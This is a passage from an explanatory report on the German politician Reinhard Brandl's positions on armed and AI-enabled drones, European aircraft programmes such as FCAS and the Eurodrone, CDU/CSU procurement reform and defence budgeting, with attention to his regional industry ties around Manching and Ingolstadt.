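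Brandl is closer to this text than to the 2024 motion because he helps run the body that drafted it, though his own part in the drafting is unknown. At the rate of use the CDU/CSU group cited for Ukraine in 2024, 100,000 drones would last ten months, so the number is less extravagant than it sounds if most of them are small and cheap. But the Bundeswehr would also need people to fly them, and a shortage of pilots is one reason armed forces want more autonomy.

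### Protecting soldiers without making force easier

Protecting soldiers is the oldest argument for armed drones. Behörden Spiegel (2025) explained that an aircraft without a crew on board can be smaller and perform manoeuvres that a pilot could not endure. Commanders can also send it on very dangerous missions without risking their own people. An armed drone already watching over a patrol can respond to an ambush sooner than a jet that has to fly in.

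Critics fear that the same advantage makes it too easy to use force. Keul (2019), speaking for the Greens in the Bundestag, argued that having armed drones tempts governments to use them, and objected to the killing of suspects without trial. She said armed drones had not made the world safer. Her main example was the American drone war, in which the US base at Ramstein in Germany plays a part.

Supporters can reply that the parliamentary mandate already guards against this. That argument is strong when the Bundestag is deciding whether to enter a conflict, but weaker once a mandate exists, because commanders then choose individual targets and a drone lowers the risk of each attack. Keul's objection also has less force for the defence of NATO territory, which now drives the purchases, than it had for missions like the one in Afghanistan, because Germany would already be at war.

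### Speed, numbers and human judgment

The case for AI is more about scale. In an April 2026 speech published by the Förderkreis Deutsches Heer, an army supporters' association, the army's deputy chief described the number of drones over Ukraine as almost unbelievable. If each drone needs its own pilot and a video link, the number of trained people limits the size of an attack, and jamming can stop it.

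The Bundeswehr study KITU 2 was meant to ease both limits. Defence Industry Europe reported that, at a demonstration near Manching, Airbus, Quantum Systems and the software company Spleenlab showed AI that lets a few operators control a large swarm despite interference. The result eases one constraint on swarms, but controlling many drones is a different task from correctly identifying what they see, and the CDU/CSU group considered such identification unreliable in 2024.

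*Mehr KI für Verteidigung und Resilienz* (Zowislo-Grünewald, Beitzinger and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the CDU-affiliated Konrad Adenauer Foundation, argues more broadly that the Bundeswehr has serious gaps in its digital capabilities and must use AI to deter an attack. It calls for a change of mindset in the forces and the ministry, and for different planning and procurement.

The main objection is that software recognises patterns but does not understand a situation. It may identify a rifle without detecting that the person holding it is surrendering, or mistake a farm vehicle for a military one. Human operators make such mistakes too, especially when tired or frightened. But one operator's error usually affects one attack, whereas a fault in shared software can affect a whole swarm. Keeping a human in charge helps only if that person has time to check each target. Someone who has to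 approve dozens of targets a minute will mostly accept what the software proposes.

The case for requiring a human decision is weakest for drone defence and much stronger when people are the target. An interceptor that destroys an incoming drone usually kills nobody, and people may die while it waits for approval. The CDU/CSU group did not separate these cases in question 33, where it contrasted limits on autonomous weapons with readiness for war. A treaty could require human approval for attacks on people and still allow automatic defence against machines. If Russia did not sign, Germany would lose some speed in attack but keep its ability to stop a drone swarm.

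### Who is responsible for a wrong target?

The law of war obliges attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians and not to attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive. These duties fall on people. If a pilot fires at a bus, investigators can ask what the pilot saw and why they fired. If software picks the bus and civilians die, possibly nobody is guilty of a crime, because the commander may have had good reason to trust the software and the programmer did not order the attack.

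Defenders of autonomous weapons answer that the state remains responsible for what its forces do, and that a commander is responsible for releasing a weapon whose effects can't be foreseen. Commanders can limit the area, the duration and the types of target, and the system can record what it detected. This argument is good where a commander knows the area is free of civilians, but much weaker in a town, where conditions change after launch. Compensation from the state would not establish who made the wrong decision, either.

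The CDU/CSU group asked for a legally secure answer to such questions in 2024, and it now leads the government that would have to provide one.

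## How does he want defence money to build a German and European technology industry?

Brandl has argued publicly for large European aircraft programmes and for the Airbus site near Ingolstadt that works on them. Before the 2025 election he also spoke about defence start-ups, as a guest on a podcast about start-up policy run by the industry association Bitkom. Bitkom listed the topics as how defence start-ups could revolutionise defence, the contents of the CSU's "Bayern Agenda", and how to support spin-offs, the companies that researchers found to market their university work. There is no known transcript or press report of the episode, so his arguments are not on record, and the host may well have chosen the topics.

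### European aircraft programmes

His clearest statement dates from September 2020, when the German and French defence ministers visited the Airbus site at Manching. Airbus (2020) quoted him as saying that the future of European defence, and of high-tech sites such as Manching, "hinges on programmes such as FCAS and the EuroDrone". He said politicians therefore had to make sure that such programmes went ahead "in a joint and balanced manner". The Eurodrone is a large surveillance drone that Airbus, Dassault and Leonardo are developing for Germany, France, Italy and Spain. He did not explain "balanced", but he probably meant a fair division of work between the partner countries. The statement comes from an Airbus press release, where one would expect praise rather than conditions.

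He also supported funding for the same programmes. On 23 June 2021 the budget committee approved the next phases of FCAS, which run until 2027 and were to cost Germany almost 4.5 billion euros, according to AFP's *Germany approves next phase of European fighter jet* (2021). Wagner, writing for the Informationsstelle Militarisierung, a group critical of rearmament, names Brandl among those who campaigned for the money and quotes him as saying that FCAS was not just one armaments project among many. Brandl's support was influential because he was his parliamentary group's rapporteur on defence contracts in that term. Wagner adds that the ministry must get parliament's consent again before it can draw the full sum.

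The committee approved the Eurodrone on 14 April 2021. According to the Left party's introduction to the Bundesregierung's *Serienproduktion der „Eurodrohne“*, no CDU/CSU or SPD member voted against it or abstained, so Brandl voted in favour if he took part.

Joint programmes spread development costs that no European country wants to bear alone, but it can take years for the partners to agree on what to build, who leads and which factory gets which part. IG Metall, the metalworkers' union, described one partner's claim to lead FCAS as a demand that German industry give itself up. It also warned that the programme's collapse would endanger military aviation companies across Europe and make Germany more dependent on the United States. Brandl's known remarks predate this dispute, and it is unclear what he would concede to save the programme.

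### The group's procurement plan of January 2025

The main text on start-ups, suppliers and research money is the *Reformplan für das Beschaffungswesen der Bundeswehr bis 2029*, which the CDU/CSU-Fraktion adopted on 28 January 2025. It contains 71 measures in 16 areas. Brandl's name does not appear in it, and there is no record that he helped to write it.

The group blamed the rules governing the procurement office in Koblenz, not its staff. The office could buy without a tender only up to 5,000 euros, so almost every project went through the full procedure. That procedure set deadlines for analysing a need but none for writing the specification that follows. Officials who wanted promotion had to leave their projects. A 2022 law offered several shortcuts, but officials almost always used the same one, which let them award a contract as a whole instead of splitting it into lots.

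The group also thought Germany was losing technical skills. Companies had cut capacity after the Cold War, and large orders, such as the successor to the Tornado jet, had gone to the United States. Spending on defence research was due to fall from about 614 million euros in 2024 to 517 million in 2025.

The main proposals were:

- **Planning:** a law that fixes the Bundeswehr's personnel, equipment and structure, so that parliament decides at the start of the process. The group also wanted to review the 25-million-euro approval, while promising not to restrict the budget committee's rights.
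- **Speed:** a much higher limit for purchases without a tender, a single court for complaints by losing bidders, more deadlines, and AI to help check long contracts. Officials should ask whether a product already on the market meets 80 percent of the requirements.
- **Start-ups:** advance payments, smaller contract packages and a state investment fund. A company that develops a product with one of the Bundeswehr's innovation hubs could receive follow-up orders without a second tender.
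- **Established manufacturers:** purchase guarantees for selected weapons and ammunition, contracts that keep factories ready in peacetime, and more predictable export rules.
- **Software:** standard interfaces, so that updates can improve a weapon over a service life of often more than 40 years. The group wanted the greatest possible degree of autonomy, in line with international law and ethical principles.
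- **Universities:** more research money and incentives to give up "civil clauses", by which universities limit themselves to civilian research.

Two of these aims conflict, because buying finished products is quick but a start-up often has only a prototype. Germany's academy of engineering, acatech, found that the focus on products already on the market favours established suppliers and makes it harder for innovative newcomers to enter. Follow-up orders without a tender would help the start-ups that reach a hub first, but would disadvantage later competitors with better products.

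The group's European policy was more conditional than Brandl's remarks at Manching. It supported joint programmes, including FCAS and the Eurodrone, where they delivered equipment faster and more efficiently and made economic sense. The group wanted German products to come first in key technologies. If Germany had to buy a large system outside Europe, the group wanted German companies to receive a significant share of the work unless this raised the cost considerably. It also wanted to prepare for a conflict in which the United States would need its ammunition and spare parts for itself.

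Preferring German suppliers protects against that risk, but it makes a European industry harder to build. If France and Italy apply the same rule, each country will pay for its own small production runs. As far as is known, Brandl has not said publicly which should come first when a German and a European solution compete.

### Why it matters which budget pays for the Eurodrone

The group complained that the previous government had moved large projects from the regular defence budget into the special fund. It named the Eurodrone, the PEGASUS reconnaissance aircraft and the P-8A Poseidon maritime patrol aircraft. The government had also opened the fund to research, ammunition, buildings, information technology, logistics and replacements for equipment given to Ukraine. In the group's view, the fund had therefore failed in its purpose of paying for additional equipment.

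Suppose, using invented figures, that the regular budget contains 2 billion euros for a drone and the special fund offers 10 billion for equipment. If the government then pays for the drone from the fund, it frees 2 billion in the regular budget.

| Illustration, in billion euros | Drone stays in the regular budget | Drone moves, freed money pays running costs | Drone moves, freed money buys other equipment |
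|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment from the regular budget | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Equipment from the special fund | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total equipment | 12 | 10 | 12 |

The Bundeswehr gets its drone in all three cases. In the second case, it goes without 2 billion euros' worth of other equipment, even though the special fund is as large as before. Moving the drone into the special fund also causes a problem later, because any remaining bills for it return to the regular budget once the fund is empty.

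The complaint therefore depends on what the government did with the freed money. According to the group, the regular budget rose by only 1.8 billion euros in 2024, to about 52 billion, and the increase merely covered higher personnel costs. That suggests the second case but does not prove it. The government could also point to the law on the fund, under which the money is for significant equipment projects, especially complex multi-year ones, a description that fits the Eurodrone well.

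Brandl is not known to have commented on these transfers, although he had worked on the defence budget shortly before them. The dispute now matters much less in practice, because since March 2025 the government has been able to borrow for the regular defence budget too and has less reason to move projects out of it.

### What the coalition has done since May 2025

The coalition has made the most progress on speeding up procurement. In early 2026 parliament passed a law that extends the simplified rules from military equipment to everything the Bundeswehr buys, including construction work. It makes advance payments easier and lets officials award large contracts without splitting them into lots. The group had wanted to remove the time limit on the 2022 law, but the new rules expire in 2035. The 25-million-euro approval requirement still applies. How Brandl voted on the law is unclear.

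The defence ministry has also reorganised itself. Bitkom's *Innovation kann nur gemeinsam gelingen* (2025) lists a new state secretary for armaments and innovation and a Bundeswehr innovation centre in Erding, near Munich, which joins the existing Cyber Innovation Hub and Cyberagentur. In January 2025 the group had asked mainly for a law to give the existing bodies a firmer basis and for an easier route from prototype to order. The new centre will help start-ups only if it can place orders or pass its products quickly to an office that can.

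Industry has asked for much the same things as the group. In a Bitkom survey reported by Munich Startup, all the companies that responded wanted much simpler procurement. Bitkom's *Operation Deftech* (2025) calls for more research funding and for talks with universities about dropping their civil clauses. Bitkom represents companies that hope to sell to the Bundeswehr, so its papers are good evidence of what holds suppliers back but weaker evidence of what the forces need.

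Much of the money still goes to large, familiar systems. On 8 October 2025 the budget committee approved 5.3 billion euros for the Eurofighter, including 3.75 billion for 20 new aircraft, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Germany approves €5.3 billion for 20 Eurofighter jets and SEAD upgrade*. The aircraft alone cost about seven times the planned defence research budget for 2025, although the payments are spread over many years. Start-ups have also won orders, including Helsing and Stark for loitering munitions.

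Germany also still depends on American suppliers. *Tagesordnung 21. und 22. Sitzung*, a Bundestag budget committee agenda, includes radios and encryption equipment to be bought with the special fund through Foreign Military Sales, the programme under which the US government sells arms to allies. Buying American radios may be the quickest way to communicate securely with American units, but it leaves German manufacturers without the orders the group wanted for them.

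### Manching, Munich and Ingolstadt

The Eurofighter order also benefits the region around Brandl's constituency. Airbus will assemble the aircraft at Manching and deliver them between 2031 and 2034, according to its *Germany orders 20 new Eurofighters to strengthen air superiority* (2025). In 2020 the site had about 5,600 Airbus employees and 1,000 soldiers. Manching lies just outside the constituency, in the district of Pfaffenhofen, but it borders Ingolstadt, where many of the site's employees probably live.

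Munich, less than an hour's drive to the south, has become Germany's centre for drone development, according to *Drones made in Bavaria to boost German army's air defenses* (Schmidt, 2025). Start-ups and research institutes there work on AI-controlled swarms, interceptor drones and mine detection. The CSU wants an armaments agreement on drones with Kyiv (*CSU fordert Rüstungsabkommen für Drohnen mit Kiew*, idowa, 2026), which could help Bavarian manufacturers. Brandl is not known to have asked for orders for any particular Munich company.

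He has some contact with the industry at home. The provisional programme in AININ's *KI-News Q4 2025* (2025) lists him for a welcome address at a start-up workshop on drone defence, held in Ingolstadt on 11 December 2025. Representatives of Quantum Systems, Rheinmetall and the missile manufacturer MBDA were also due to speak. TH Ingolstadt's *Startup opportunities* reports that about 80 people attended and worked on detecting drones, deciding how to respond and stopping them. It does not mention Brandl, so it is uncertain whether he spoke.

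AININ, the research alliance whose supervisory board Brandl chairs, has little to do with weapons. Its seven founders were two universities, the city, Audi, the retailer MediaMarktSaturn, the local hospital and the Fraunhofer research organisation, according to the Bayerische Staatsregierung's *Ingolstadt wird bedeutender Standort für anwendungsorientierte Zukunftsforschung zu Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2019). AININ lists its research areas as trade, health, production and mobility. Brandl has said it is important to steadily build up an AI research network in the region, according to KU Eichstätt-Ingolstadt's *AININ becomes new "An-Institut" of the KU and the THI*. The technical university has a closer link to the arms industry, since Airbus Defence and Space pays for a professorship there in software and systems engineering, according to TH Ingolstadt's *AI mobility node takes off*.

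Some people in Bavaria object to the growth of this industry. idowa's *Kritik an Rüstung auf dem Antikriegstag des DGBs Freising-Erding* reports that a local trade union leader criticised plans to bring Helsing and a defence laboratory to an air base. Bavaria's universities have formed an alliance for security research, and idowa's *Forschung für das Militär* describes a dispute over whether the alliance puts science at the service of rearmament. Brandl's view on these objections is unknown.

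Local knowledge helps a member examine defence contracts. Someone who knows the engineers at Manching can ask why a test is late and judge whether the answer makes sense. This matters more because few outsiders can check the contracts. Brandl's engineering degrees help for the same reason.

The concern is that such a member hears about a programme mainly from people whose jobs depend on it. In 2020 Brandl linked the future of European defence to the future of sites like Manching. The two interests often coincide, but a foreign aircraft may be cheaper or arrive sooner, and a budget rapporteur has to be willing to say so. It is unknown whether Brandl ever pressed Airbus on price or delay.

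None of this suggests improper conduct. Members of all parties speak up for local employers. When MBDA won an order worth 375.9 million euros in June 2024, Andreas Mehltretter (2024) of the SPD welcomed it as a boost for Schrobenhausen, another town near Ingolstadt. LobbyControl's *Ausgewählte ehrenamtliche Nebentätigkeiten von Mitgliedern des Bundestages in rüstungspolitischen Organisationen* also notes that Brandl had disclosed his honorary post in a security policy association, which he held during an earlier term while sitting on both the defence and budget committees.
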